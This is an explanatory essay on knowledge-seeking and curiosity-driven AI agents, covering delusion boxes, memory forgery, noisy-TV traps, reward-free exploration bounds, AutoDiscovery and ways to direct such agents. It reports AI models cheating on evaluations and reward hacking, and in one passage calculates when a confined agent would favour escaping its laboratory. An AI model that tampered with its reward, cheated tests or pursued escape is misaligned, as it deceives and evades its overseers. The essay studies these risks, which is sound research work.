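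Hibbard also points out that the protection disappears in a world without chance. Once the agent has learned the pattern perfectly, it no longer needs to observe it. In this example the delusion would then do no harm, since the agent could match the switch without seeing it. A greater limitation is that the designer must describe what matters in advance, and the description must fit something in the model that the agent later learns, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent needs no such description.

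Hibbard reconciles his result with Ring and Orseau's by noting that his agent's utility depends on its actions as well as its observations. The same is true of the knowledge-seeking agent, which isn't surprised by the display because it has a record of programming it. Both agents resist the box because they judge an observation by considering what they did to produce it. Establishing exactly which utilities have this protection would require a more general theory. Wyeth and Hutter remark that Orseau's framework suggests a wide class of utility functions but doesn't develop it rigorously.

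### Gaps in the argument

Hibbard observes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs. Their statement about knowledge-seeking concerns an agent that already knows which world it is in and can foresee the result of every action, but whose utility still measures how much an initially ignorant agent would learn from each history. They expect a real learner to behave similarly. Orseau's convergence theorem supports this for deterministic worlds and suitable horizons, but it doesn't limit how long the learner might use the box first.

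*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) adds two conditions. First, the agent must still be unable to predict the outside world, since otherwise it would have nothing left to learn there and no reason to prefer it to the box. Second, the box must be unable to generate random observations. Random observations, like the static on a detuned television, could trap an agent that seeks surprise but not one that seeks information gain.

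Even a box without randomness could hold the attention of an agent with limited computing power. The ideal agent can work out in advance what any program will display, but a real agent could write a short program that prints the digits of pi from the billionth onward and be surprised by each one. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that researchers have developed many kinds of intrinsic motivation for agents that are not constrained relative to their environment. A designer could count only information about the outside world, and the agent would then gain nothing from the digits. It is debatable whether watching them is self-deception, because the agent does learn the digits.

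### Erasing and forging memories

An agent that could erase its memory might learn the same thing repeatedly. In the earlier example of the sealed box, looking inside gives the agent 1 bit of information. If it then erased its memory of the contents, it could look again and gain another bit.

Whether this pays depends on how the agent counts. Under the definition of information gain, wiping the memory costs 1 bit and looking again only recovers it. If each turn counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the loss comes first and weighs slightly more:

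$$-0.99 + 0.98 = -0.01$$

Ring and Orseau's agent counts utility at only one future turn, so it would gain nothing by forgetting and relearning something before then. But a carelessly written program might add up the information gained from observations without subtracting what the agent forgets. The agent could then score one bit each time it forgot and relearned the same fact, and it could repeat this forever. The standard theory doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that the agent always remembers its full history. A designer could prevent it by having the agent judge every plan by what it knows now. An agent that knows what is in the sealed box expects to learn nothing from a second look, even if it will have forgotten the contents by then.

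The environment might also alter the agent's memory. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, show that an agent can sometimes detect a forgery by checking whether it would have taken the actions in its record. An environment can get around this check by letting the agent act for a while, deleting the later half of the new memories, changing the last remaining observation, and then repeating the process. The agent did take every action left in the record, so the check finds nothing wrong.

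A reliable clock prevents this deception, because the agent can check whether its memory has the right number of turns. Even with a clock, some environments can deceive reward-driven and prediction-seeking agents infinitely often. These agents' behaviour eventually becomes predictable, so the environment can invent a past containing the actions they would have taken. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can deceive a knowledge-seeking agent only finitely often. If the agent's actions were predictable, it would never try some action, and so would never distinguish two worlds that differ only in the result of that action. That would contradict the theorem that it eventually learns to explore as well as possible.

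They concede that this argument has a gap, because a forger might be able to turn a genuine record into a false one by a mechanical rule, without predicting the agent's actions. The argument also applies only to deterministic worlds and does not cover an agent that erases its own memory on purpose. Environments that destroy or rewrite the agent raise further problems.

### When no hypothesis is true

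The agent can also mistake noise for progress if the true world is not among its hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 90 percent of the time and that it lands tails 90 percent of the time. If the agent considers the two equally likely, it expects to gain 0.53 bits from a toss, the same as from the 90 percent sensor in the previous section.

The first toss raises one hypothesis to 0.9, as expected. The agent then gives the second toss only an 18 percent chance of pointing the other way, but the real chance is 50 percent. If the second toss does point the other way, the agent is back at even odds and has learned nothing. If it keeps tossing, its beliefs will return to even odds repeatedly. Its total gain can never exceed the 1 bit of uncertainty it started with, yet it always expects the next toss to teach it more. If it has nothing else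 to learn, it will toss the coin forever.

Orseau's 2011 agent has the same trouble with the detuned television, and he says in the interview that one could well call this "self-delusion". Adding the missing hypothesis solves the problem. An agent that also considered the hypothesis that the coin is fair would soon settle on it and stop tossing. The 2013 agent already has such hypotheses, so it handles a fair coin without trouble. Any agent that runs on a real computer considers far fewer hypotheses, and its designer can't be sure that the true one is among them.

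### When the measure is a trained estimate

A practical system would have to estimate how much it had learned, probably with a trained neural network. Its utility would then be a number that software computes, and that number could rise even if the agent learned nothing. If the agent could tamper with the software, it would be like Ring and Orseau's reward-driven agent, and their threshold would apply to it.

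*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) describes a way to train language models that look up documents, using a reward based on information gain. Unlike the ideal agent, language models do not update their beliefs perfectly, and a misleading document can leave them more uncertain. The training reward is also only an estimate of information gain, and differs from the reduction in entropy that defines it.

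Entropy is also a flawed measure of success because it measures an agent's confidence rather than its accuracy, so an agent certain of something false would score as well as one certain of the truth. The ideal agent can't exploit this, since it knows that a one-sided source will push its beliefs in one direction and allows for that in advance. But a trained system might learn that reading one-sided sources raises its score. Its designers could test its beliefs against observations it didn't choose, but it might then learn to exploit the test instead.

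Systems trained with rewards already exploit their scoring. In 2025, Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, and it learned to cheat in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimated how long a person would need for the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, but METR considers neither figure robust. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models and found that all of them cheated.

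Some models cheat much more than others, however. On a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. This range suggests that training can reduce the problem considerably. But these models cheated on tasks that people had set, and developers did not train them to seek knowledge for its own sake, so the results can't show whether a model trained to do so would cheat less.

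## Why an undirected learner might be more useful

An agent that gains nothing by deceiving itself could still spend all its time learning things nobody needs. Orseau's case for the agent is mostly about autonomy, and in the MIRI interview he doesn't claim that it would be more useful to people than a reward-driven agent. He does find the idea philosophically attractive, because for an agent whose only goal is to learn, forming accurate beliefs and pursuing its goal become the same activity.

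The arguments for usefulness come mainly from other researchers, most of whom were studying simpler explorers than Orseau's agent.

### Nobody has to write a reward first

To give a reward-driven agent a job, a designer has to express the job as a numerical reward, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. If a cleaning robot gets a reward for every gram of dust it picks up, it may learn to empty its bag onto the floor and start again. Designers usually write a reward, watch what the agent does and then correct the reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can waste a lot of data, because the agent may have to explore again after each correction.

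A knowledge-seeking agent avoids this work, but it also doesn't clean the floor. Anyone who wants a clean floor must eventually specify what counts as clean, so undirected learning only postpones the problem.

Postponing the reward could still help. By the time somebody writes it, the agent has a model of the house, which a planner can use to predict what the reward would lead to. If the model captures that the bag can be emptied, the designer could discover the trick in a simulation and fix the reward before the robot acts on it, though the designer would still have to recognise the trick as a mistake.

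### The agent doesn't settle for a known payoff

Suppose an agent faces a row of twenty doors, each with two levers. One lever opens the door and the other sends the agent back to the start. The only reward is behind the last door. An agent that pulls levers at random gets through all twenty about once in a million attempts. Until then it receives no reward, so it has nothing to learn from. A knowledge-seeking agent would identify one wrong lever with each failure, and would get through in at most 21 attempts.

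*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a 2018 review, claims more broadly that curiosity plays a key role in solving real-world problems where rewards are rare or deceptive. A deceptive reward leads the agent away from something better, like the lever that kept AIXI out of the corridor.

The door example is a little unfair to reward-driven agents. Jin and colleagues note that some reward-driven methods give the agent an extra incentive to visit new states, and that theorists have proved these methods efficient. Such an agent would also get through the doors quickly. The argument is stronger against agents that stop exploring once they have found something good enough. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) attributes the knowledge-seeking agent's more effective learning to its focus on exploration.

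Orseau also thinks the 2013 agent would not stay too long with one source of information, and might explore elsewhere before coming back to it. He says only that this "seems" so and offers no proof in the interview.

But a person with a particular goal usually wants exploration to end eventually. *BayesEvolve* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes candidate solutions to an optimisation problem. The system keeps explicit beliefs about how good each candidate might be, and gives uncertain ones a bonus that shrinks over time, so the search gradually concentrates on the best candidates. It made better use of a fixed number of evaluations than systems that only kept a record of past results. Wu and colleagues tested it on artificial mathematical functions and left laboratory science to future work. A pure knowledge-seeker would have no reason to concentrate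 on good candidates, since a bad one can be just as informative.

### What it learns can serve many tasks

A reward-driven agent learns mostly about the parts of the world that matter for its reward. If its task changes, much of what it knows may be irrelevant. An agent that has learned how the whole world works could, in principle, plan for any task.

Jin and colleagues formalized this idea. In their setting, an agent first explores a world without any reward and records what happens. After it stops exploring, someone gives it a reward function, and it must use its records to calculate a near-optimal policy. The person may choose the reward after seeing the records, and may request policies for any number of other rewards.

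The world has $S$ states and $A$ actions. The agent always sees which state it is in, and after $H$ steps the world resets and a new episode begins. The agent explores in two stages:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, it practises reaching that state at that step. It does this by giving itself a reward of 1 for being there and 0 otherwise, and it keeps the routes that it learns.
2. It then follows those routes at random. When it reaches the state that a route leads to, it takes a random action and records where it ends up.

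The agent uses these records to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. An ordinary planning algorithm can then combine the estimates with any reward someone provides.

The agent will learn almost nothing about a state that even the best policy reaches only once in a million episodes. This does little harm, because no policy could collect a reward there often enough to matter. Jin and colleagues therefore require the agent to learn only about states that some policy can reach with a reasonable probability.

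Let $\epsilon$ be the largest acceptable gap between the agent's total reward per episode and the best possible total. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed is

$$\text{one known reward: } \frac{SAH^2}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{any later reward: at least } \frac{S^2AH^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

The second expression is a lower limit on the number of episodes any method needs in the worst case. The paper's algorithm needs about $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes when $\epsilon$ is small, so it matches the limit except in how it depends on the episode length $H$.

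Preparing for every reward takes at least $S$ times as much learning as preparing for one. This is roughly because an agent with a known reward only has to learn a single number for each action, how good it is, while an agent that must be ready for any reward has to learn how likely each action is to lead to each of the $S$ states.

In a world with 100 states, undirected exploration takes at least about 100 times as many episodes as exploring for a single task. If every task would otherwise need its own exploration, undirected exploration starts to save episodes after roughly 100 tasks. With the guarantee that Jin and colleagues prove for their algorithm, that number of tasks is multiplied by another factor of $H^3$. These are worst-case figures, and undirected exploration might become worthwhile much sooner in an easier world. But somebody with one clear task is generally better off telling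 the agent what it is.

The theorem also depends on the world being small and resetting after every episode. An agent that falls into a trap is free again at the start of the next episode, whereas Orseau's agent has only one life. Later work relaxed the first condition. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the approach to worlds that a fixed list of $d$ numerical features can describe. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound for this kind of setting, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure:

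$$\frac{d^3H^6\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The number of states no longer appears, so the world could be enormous. But somebody has to supply suitable features, and the episodes still reset.

Orseau's 2013 agent needs neither features nor resets, and a planner could eventually use its predictions for any reward that depends on what the agent observes. But there is no limit on how long the learning takes, so the person with the task might have to wait indefinitely.

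### Curiosity in trained networks

Researchers have also trained neural networks to explore without an outside reward. A common method uses one network to predict the next observation $o_t$ and rewards the agent for the size of the error in the prediction $\hat o_t$:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat o_t - o_t \rVert^2$$

The network's error should be large in unfamiliar places and shrink as it learns. The agent then moves on, much as a knowledge-seeking agent would.

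*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) shows how such agents behave when driven only by curiosity. In a robot simulation, one agent learned something like juggling. When curious agents controlled both sides in a game of Pong, they learned to keep rallies going. This took real control of the ball, but an agent trained to win would have tried to end the rallies.

The same study put a television in a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed their learning, although in long runs they sometimes still learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. The television stays rewarding forever, as static does for the Shannon agent. Prediction error can also stay high without randomness, if the network is too weak to learn a pattern or the agent sees only part of what is going on.

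One of the two methods in that test seemed to offer some protection. It trains a network to identify the agent's action from the observations before and after it, then predicts only the features useful for this. Those features can exclude ordinary static, which the agent's actions don't affect. The protection fails when the agent has a remote control, because its actions then change the picture.

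*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to Schmidhuber's work in 1991. His first solution was to reward the agent for reducing its errors, rather than for the errors themselves. Other researchers reduced the reward for states that the agent had already visited many times. This worked reliably in small grid worlds, but in a large world an agent may rarely see the same state twice. Aleatoric uncertainty is the technical term for noise, and if a network can estimate how much of an error is noise, the agent can ignore that part. For example, if the television produces an error of 100 and the network estimates that all 100 comes from noise, the agent gets no reward. An unfamiliar room with an error of 10 and estimated noise of 1 would earn a reward of 9.

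*Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) takes a different approach to what some researchers call the "couch-potato" issue. Its method trains the network to represent consecutive frames as similarly as possible. Random frames have nothing in common except their average, so they all get nearly the same representation, which is easy to predict.

These solutions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a harder test in which the agent carries the television with it and can watch at any time. The new method achieved a moderate improvement, 0.9 against 0.85, and was the only curiosity method that beat an agent with no curiosity. However, the television still attracted the agent using this method more than anything else did.

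Two other projects address more directly whether undirected learning is useful. Plan2Explore (2020) trains several networks to predict the same thing and seeks out situations where their predictions disagree. With enough data, the networks all predict the average of random noise such as television static, so they stop disagreeing about it. When the system is given a task, it plans using the model it has already learned. The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (2021) lets agents practise without a reward, then tests how quickly they learn twelve movement tasks. The eight methods in its first evaluation made progress but did not solve the benchmark.

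However, better estimates may not be enough, because Viteri and colleagues found a problem in 2026 with some of the standard curiosity rewards themselves.

### A system that looks for surprising results

The closest current system to a knowledge-seeking agent works with datasets instead of mazes. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI, describes a program in which language models explore a dataset without a research question. The program proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and uses the results to decide what to investigate next. It prioritizes hypotheses whose results change the language model's beliefs, a change the researchers call "Bayesian surprise". This measure is closer to the 2013 agent's information gain than to the improbability of an observation.

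To measure a belief, the program asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the answers. It then shows the model the test results and asks another 30 times. If the model answers "true" $k$ times before and $k'$ times after, the average beliefs are

$$\text{before: } \frac{1 + k}{32}, \qquad \text{after: } \frac{1 + k + k'}{62}$$

The program counts a discovery as surprising only if the model's average belief crosses 0.5. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times before the test and 3 times after it. Its belief falls from 25/32, or 0.78, to 28/62, or 0.45, so the discovery counts. If it answers "true" 10 times after the test, its belief falls only to 0.56, so the discovery doesn't count.

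The program does this arithmetic because the language model can't do it reliably. In an experiment that Agarwal and colleagues added in February 2026, a model gave a probability of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. They then showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against. The model's estimate dropped to 0.51, as if there had been no earlier estimate. Combining the two estimates by Bayes' rule gave 0.74.

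A tree search chooses what to test next. Each hypothesis is a branch that can lead to further hypotheses, and the search divides its effort between branches that have produced surprises and branches it has hardly explored. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset. The tree search found 5 to 29 percent more surprising results than simpler search methods, and it did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. All the methods used the same measure of surprise, so the result is evidence for the tree search but little evidence about whether surprise is a good thing to look for.

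A study with human raters addresses that question better. People with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field rated hypotheses from four datasets. The paper gives the number of hypotheses as "500+" in one place and 1,620 in another. The table compares four versions of the program, each searching for something different. The last three asked the language model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

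| What the program looked for | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says "surprising" | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says "interesting" | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says "useful" | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the change in belief was by far the best way to find results that surprise people. Agarwal and colleagues describe the raters as domain experts, but some had little familiarity with the subject. This seems to have made little difference, since the figure was 0.64 for raters with low familiarity and 0.62 for those with high.

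The ratings for usefulness are almost identical in all four rows. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. They may be right, but the ratings also don't show that searching for surprise produces more useful results than the alternatives.

A follow-up found that the program was counting some discoveries more than once, because it always compared new results with the language model's beliefs from before the search began. After discovering that income predicts health, it could count the same pattern among women as another surprise, then again among men, and so on. An ideal knowledge-seeking agent would avoid this because it updates its beliefs after every observation.

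Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, gave the model the most relevant earlier findings before asking what it believed. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to 53.3, or about 37 percent. On a smaller scale, human experts judged that earlier findings already pointed to 13 of 44 surprising results in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

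Correcting the reward alone did not change how many new surprises the program found. The program improved only when the researchers also changed how it chose hypotheses, filtering out those that earlier results had already made predictable and favouring those least like anything it had tested. Total surprise, measured with updated beliefs, then rose by 31 percent on average. So a practical system with a better measure of learning may still need separate help to act on it.

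### Findings that nobody asked for

The best practical reason to let a system choose its own questions may be that people can only ask questions that have occurred to them. Researchers had long considered invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer, to be relatively "immune cold", meaning it provokes little immune response. Ai2 (2026) reports that AutoDiscovery found more immune activity than expected in a large public cancer dataset. A team from Ai2 and the Providence health system then found the same pattern in a separate group of patients, and saw immune cells around the tumours in laboratory samples. The team thinks immunotherapy for this cancer deserves broader investigation, but has not shown that the treatment would work.

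Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* gives an example from social science. Sanchaita Hazra, an economist at the University of Utah, was studying whether academics edit human-written and AI-written abstracts differently. AutoDiscovery found that people with doctorates changed AI-written abstracts substantially more than people with lower degrees did, an effect she had not been looking for. Hazra later confirmed the result independently. She estimates that finding results like this would take a doctoral student a couple of weeks, while the program needed a few hours.

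These accounts come from Ai2, which makes the product and had many cases to choose from. *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (Ai2, 2026) reports that users had generated over 46,000 hypotheses by the end of May 2026. A few successful examples don't show how many of the others were worth reading.

Chance is another reason for caution. If a program tests 500 false hypotheses at the usual 5 percent level, about 25 will look true by chance. A program that looks for surprises is especially likely to select these flukes, because a result that contradicts well-founded beliefs is more often wrong than one that fits them. This is why the second group of patients matters so much in the cancer example. People used it to establish that the pattern the program had found was more than an accident of the first dataset.

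### A bit about sand and a bit about a disease

The main objection to this is that the amount of information in an observation is unrelated to its value to anyone. A knowledge-seeking agent counts a bit of information about grains of sand as much as a bit about a disease.

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves a decision. If $U$ is how good the outcome is for the person who decides, $a$ is the decision and $o$ is what they observe first, the value is

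$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

The first term is the result of deciding after the observation, and the second is the result of deciding without it. If the observation can't change the decision, the two are equal and the value is zero.

Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of having a disease that does 100 units of harm if untreated. The treatment always works but does 20 units of harm itself. Without a test, treating the patient does 20 units of harm and not treating does 10 on average, so the doctor doesn't treat. With a perfect test, the doctor treats only if the patient is ill, and the average harm falls to $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ units. The test therefore prevents 8 units of harm on average.

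A cheaper test is positive for 80 percent of ill patients and 40 percent of healthy ones. A positive result raises the chance of disease from 10 to 18 percent. Treatment is worthwhile only above 20 percent, so the test is worth nothing because the doctor would not treat the patient whatever the result.

The third option is to weigh a grain of sand that is equally likely to fall into any of 1,024 weight classes.

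| Observation | Expected information gain (bits) | Value to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing a grain of sand | 10 | 0 |
| Perfect test | 0.47 | 8 |
| Cheap test | 0.04 | 0 |

If each observation takes one turn, the knowledge-seeking agent weighs the sand first. It also prefers weighing the next grain to running the perfect test, as long as one grain's weight reveals nothing about another's. On a beach with a billion grains, weighing one per second, it would test the patient after about 32 years.

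One could reply that nobody knows in advance which facts will be useful, which is a fair point and the usual defence of basic research. If knowing the weight of a grain had a one in a thousand chance of later preventing 20,000 units of harm, its expected value would be 20, more than that of the perfect test. But that argument depends on an estimate of how useful the information might be, and the knowledge-seeking agent makes no such estimate. It would weigh the sand even if it were certain that the result would never matter to anyone.

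The users of AutoDiscovery largely avoid this problem by choosing the data. An oncologist who gives the program a cancer dataset keeps it from studying irrelevant subjects such as sand. The program is undirected only within that dataset, and people still have to pick out the results that matter. Most AI tools for science are even less autonomous. In February 2026, Ai2 described them as starting only when a researcher provides the question.

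## Why it is hard to get the agent to solve a given problem

AutoDiscovery works only with the dataset its user chooses, but Orseau's agent can investigate anything in the world within its reach. An oncologist could ask it why a treatment fails in some patients, but it would pursue that question only if it expected to learn more from it than from anything else it could investigate.

In the 2014 paper, Orseau describes the agent's goal as "to entirely explore its world in an optimal way". That goal doesn't mention a person or a task, and in the MIRI interview he doesn't discuss how anyone might get the agent to do a particular task. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues consider the general case of an agent that decides what to do entirely on its own, without considering anybody's needs, and call it "useless, perhaps even dangerous". They add that nobody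 can teach such an agent, and propose a weaker kind of autonomy.

Without changing the agent's utility function, a person can influence the agent only through what it observes and what its actions can reveal. Most of the usual ways of directing a worker or a machine therefore fail, and a few work temporarily.

### Rewards and instructions

Suppose an engineer gives an agent 100 points for every tray of screws it sorts. A reward-driven agent would sort screws to earn the points, but a knowledge-seeking agent values the points only as an observation it can learn from. Once it can predict them, seeing them again has no value to it.

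An unpredictable reward keeps the agent interested a little longer. If the engineer rewards only some trays, and the agent initially considers every reward rate equally likely, it learns about 0.28 bits about the rate from the first tray. After a hundred trays, it learns only about 0.007 bits from the next one. Raising the reward to a million points would give the agent only one new fact to learn.

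The engineer could also keep the reward unpredictable forever by tossing a coin for each tray. But the 2013 agent of Orseau and colleagues would have no reason to keep sorting once it had learned that the rewards were random. The older Shannon agent might keep sorting, but it could get the same unpredictability more quickly by tossing a coin itself.

If someone tells a knowledge-seeking agent to repair a pump, it learns that the pump is probably broken and that this person wants it repaired. Both facts improve its model of the world, but neither gives it a reason to repair the pump. If the agent is sure the person will thank it for obeying, but thinks two reactions to disobedience are equally likely, then it would learn 1 bit from the person's reaction to disobedience and nothing from their reaction to obedience. Telling the agent not to open a cabinet can make it more likely to do so, because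 the order suggests that the cabinet holds something interesting.

*Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) distinguishes learners that try to find out what a teacher would like them to do from learners that want to get something from the teacher, such as rewards or knowledge of how the world works. The survey covers the first kind, and Orseau's agent clearly belongs to the second.

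In one of Cederborg's examples, a cleaning robot doesn't know whether it may sweep dust under the rug. If the teacher sees only the clean floor and approves, the robot still doesn't know. So it sweeps the dust under the rug while the teacher is watching. A knowledge-seeking agent might do the same experiment, because the teacher's reaction is informative. But the cleaning robot would then use the answer to clean the way its teacher likes, while the knowledge-seeking agent would use it only to predict the teacher better.

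A knowledge-seeking agent can learn from a teacher without taking on the task the teacher wants done. Cederborg describes a robot whose goal is to increase the number of outcomes it can produce. It imitates whoever gives the most informative demonstrations for its current level of skill. A surgeon could probably attract a knowledge-seeking agent in the same way, by demonstrating an operation it had never seen. The agent would watch closely and might try the operation itself to learn what watching had not shown, but it would not take over the surgeon's patients.

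### Routine work

Most useful work is repetitive, and the agent drops repetitive work as soon as it can predict the results. Tightening identical bolts teaches it almost nothing after the first few. Inspecting welds keeps teaching it something, because it can't predict exactly which ones are faulty. If one weld in a hundred is faulty, each inspection gives the agent 0.08 bits of information on average. Weighing a grain of sand on the beach from the previous section gave it 10 bits, so it would inspect welds only if it had hardly anything else to do, and it would still have no reason to mend the faulty ones.

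Teachers have a milder version of this problem with children. Sigaud and colleagues describe how children avoid spending much time on goals that are too easy or too difficult. A tutor first has to recruit the child by getting the child to adopt the tutor's goal in place of their own. The tutor then uses incentives to keep the child working towards that goal, and steps in when the child might give up out of frustration. A good tutor also adjusts the difficulty by breaking a hard task into parts and letting the child do as much as possible alone.

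Adjusting the difficulty would also work on a knowledge-seeking agent, as long as the agent still learned something from each part of the task, but the other techniques mostly would not. According to Sigaud and colleagues, children gradually internalise what their tutors say and come to guide and judge themselves in the same way. Orseau's agent could predict everything its tutor was about to say without adopting any of the tutor's aims.

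### Making the problem worth studying

A person can do better by choosing a problem whose answer the agent doesn't know and making that answer quick to find. Calling the problem fascinating doesn't help, because the ideal agent works out for itself how many bits it expects to gain per turn.

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Identifying it is worth 10 bits to a knowledge-seeking agent, as much as weighing one grain of sand. But the search takes about 500 tests on average, and the first is worth only 0.011 bits because it will almost certainly fail. An agent with access to a beach would weigh sand instead and never start the search.

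Now suppose the laboratory lets the agent test mixtures of compounds, and that the compounds don't interfere with each other. A test on a mixture of 512 compounds is equally likely to succeed or fail, so it yields 1 bit, and ten such tests identify the right compound. This makes the problem about ninety times as attractive per turn without changing the agent or offering it anything. Better instruments are probably the most natural way to direct this kind of agent. They also help human researchers, so the effort isn't wasted if the agent ignores them.

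One bit per turn is still less than ten, however, so somebody also has to keep the agent away from the sand.

### Controlling what it can observe

If a knowledge-seeking agent is in a closed laboratory where the only unknowns concern a bacterium, it will study the bacterium. This works well when the problem fits inside a dataset, but a physical laboratory is much harder to restrict. Dust, flickering lamps, door hinges and the habits of assistants can all teach the agent something. Ring and Orseau write that their knowledge-seeking agent is "interested in every part of its environment". They present this as an advantage, since it explains why the agent doesn't hide in a delusion box, but it is a problem for someone who wants the agent to study only one part.

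Confinement also makes the outside world more attractive. Suppose the agent has 50 bits left to learn in the laboratory and could collect 100,000 bits outside before its horizon. An escape plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success then has an expected gain of 100 bits, twice as much as finishing the research. As the research progresses, the agent has less left to learn inside, so escape becomes relatively more attractive.

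A designer could try to build an agent with no hypotheses about an outside world. The agent would then see no reason to leave the laboratory, but it would also misunderstand anything there that had an outside cause, such as a delivery of new samples. This would seriously handicap a system meant to find things out.

### Paying in knowledge

The remaining option is a trade, in which someone offers to tell the agent something it doesn't know once it has done a task. The task can be as dull as necessary, because the agent does it to get the information.

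An illustration with invented numbers shows what the payer has to offer. The task takes 10 steps and teaches the agent 0.1 bits in total. If the agent explored freely instead, it would gain 5 bits per step. It believes with probability 0.8 that the payer will keep the promise. All turns up to a fixed horizon count equally, and there is enough left to explore to fill them, so 10 steps of work mean 10 fewer steps of exploration. For a payment of $B$ bits, the agent accepts if

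$$0.1 + 0.8B > 10 \times 5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad B > \frac{50 - 0.1}{0.8} \approx 62.4$$

The agent therefore needs an offer of more than about 62 bits of information. It also gains up to 0.72 bits from finding out whether the promise is kept, which reduces the offer needed by less than one bit.

The information offered to the agent in exchange for solving the problem need not be a great discovery. For example, 62 bits is only slightly more than an agent on a beach would learn by weighing six grains of sand. How much information must be offered depends mainly on what else the agent could be doing and how far it trusts whoever makes the offer.

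| Free exploration (bits per step) | Chance of being paid | Minimum payment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 124.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent has little left to learn about the world, so the 0.1 bits it learns from the task itself make up for the lost exploration.

The calculation changes if the task only postpones the agent's exploration. Suppose that only 20 steps of exploration remain, at 5 bits each, and the horizon is 100 steps away. The agent has time for both the task and all of its exploration, so it gives up nothing by working. It would do the task for any amount of information, even the 0.1 bits alone.

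The agent might still delay the task. If each turn counts equally, it gains as much by doing the task last as by doing it first. Leike allows the horizon to depend on the current turn, and if the horizon moves forward with every turn, the agent can always do the task later. Whoever makes the offer can prevent this by setting a deadline.

An agent that discounts the future is in between. With the discount factor of 0.99 per turn used in the maze experiments, the 20 remaining steps of exploration are worth 91 discounted bits if the agent starts now and 82 if it starts ten turns later, so it loses about 9 bits by waiting. Someone who wants it to solve a problem first must offer about 12 bits, because the promised information arrives later and might not arrive at all. That is much less than 62, so less information is enough to persuade an agent that has little left to explore and plenty of time.

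The information offered for solving the problem must also arrive within the agent's horizon. The maze agents of Aslanides and colleagues looked only 6 turns ahead, so they would have refused a 10-step task however much information they were offered at the end. Such an agent could be given the information in instalments, for example after every fifth step, provided each instalment made up for the exploration it had missed.

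### Why payment fails over time

A secret can reward a knowledge-seeking agent for only one task, because the agent gains nothing from hearing it again, whereas a reward-driven agent values its hundredth reward as much as its first. If someone knows 10,000 bits that the agent doesn't, and must reveal 62.4 of them for each task, they can get at most 160 tasks done.

Someone who offers the agent secrets in exchange for solving problems can have fewer left to offer even without trading any, because the agent keeps learning. If it works out the source of a river from the chemistry of the water, the location can no longer be offered as a secret. Making an offer may speed this up, because the agent must know roughly what a secret is about to value it, and so learns where to look.

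As the agent learns, exploring teaches it less, so a person can also get it to solve a problem by offering less information in return. Sigaud and colleagues mention somewhat similar experiments, in which children who had played freely with a toy before a tutor stepped in developed their own interests, which the tutor could then guide. A person might likewise let the agent explore first and make offers later, but this would work only if the person's secrets were harder to discover than everything else. That is possible in a small laboratory with a locked archive. In the open world, the agent would probably discover most of what a person knows long before it ran out of other things to explore.

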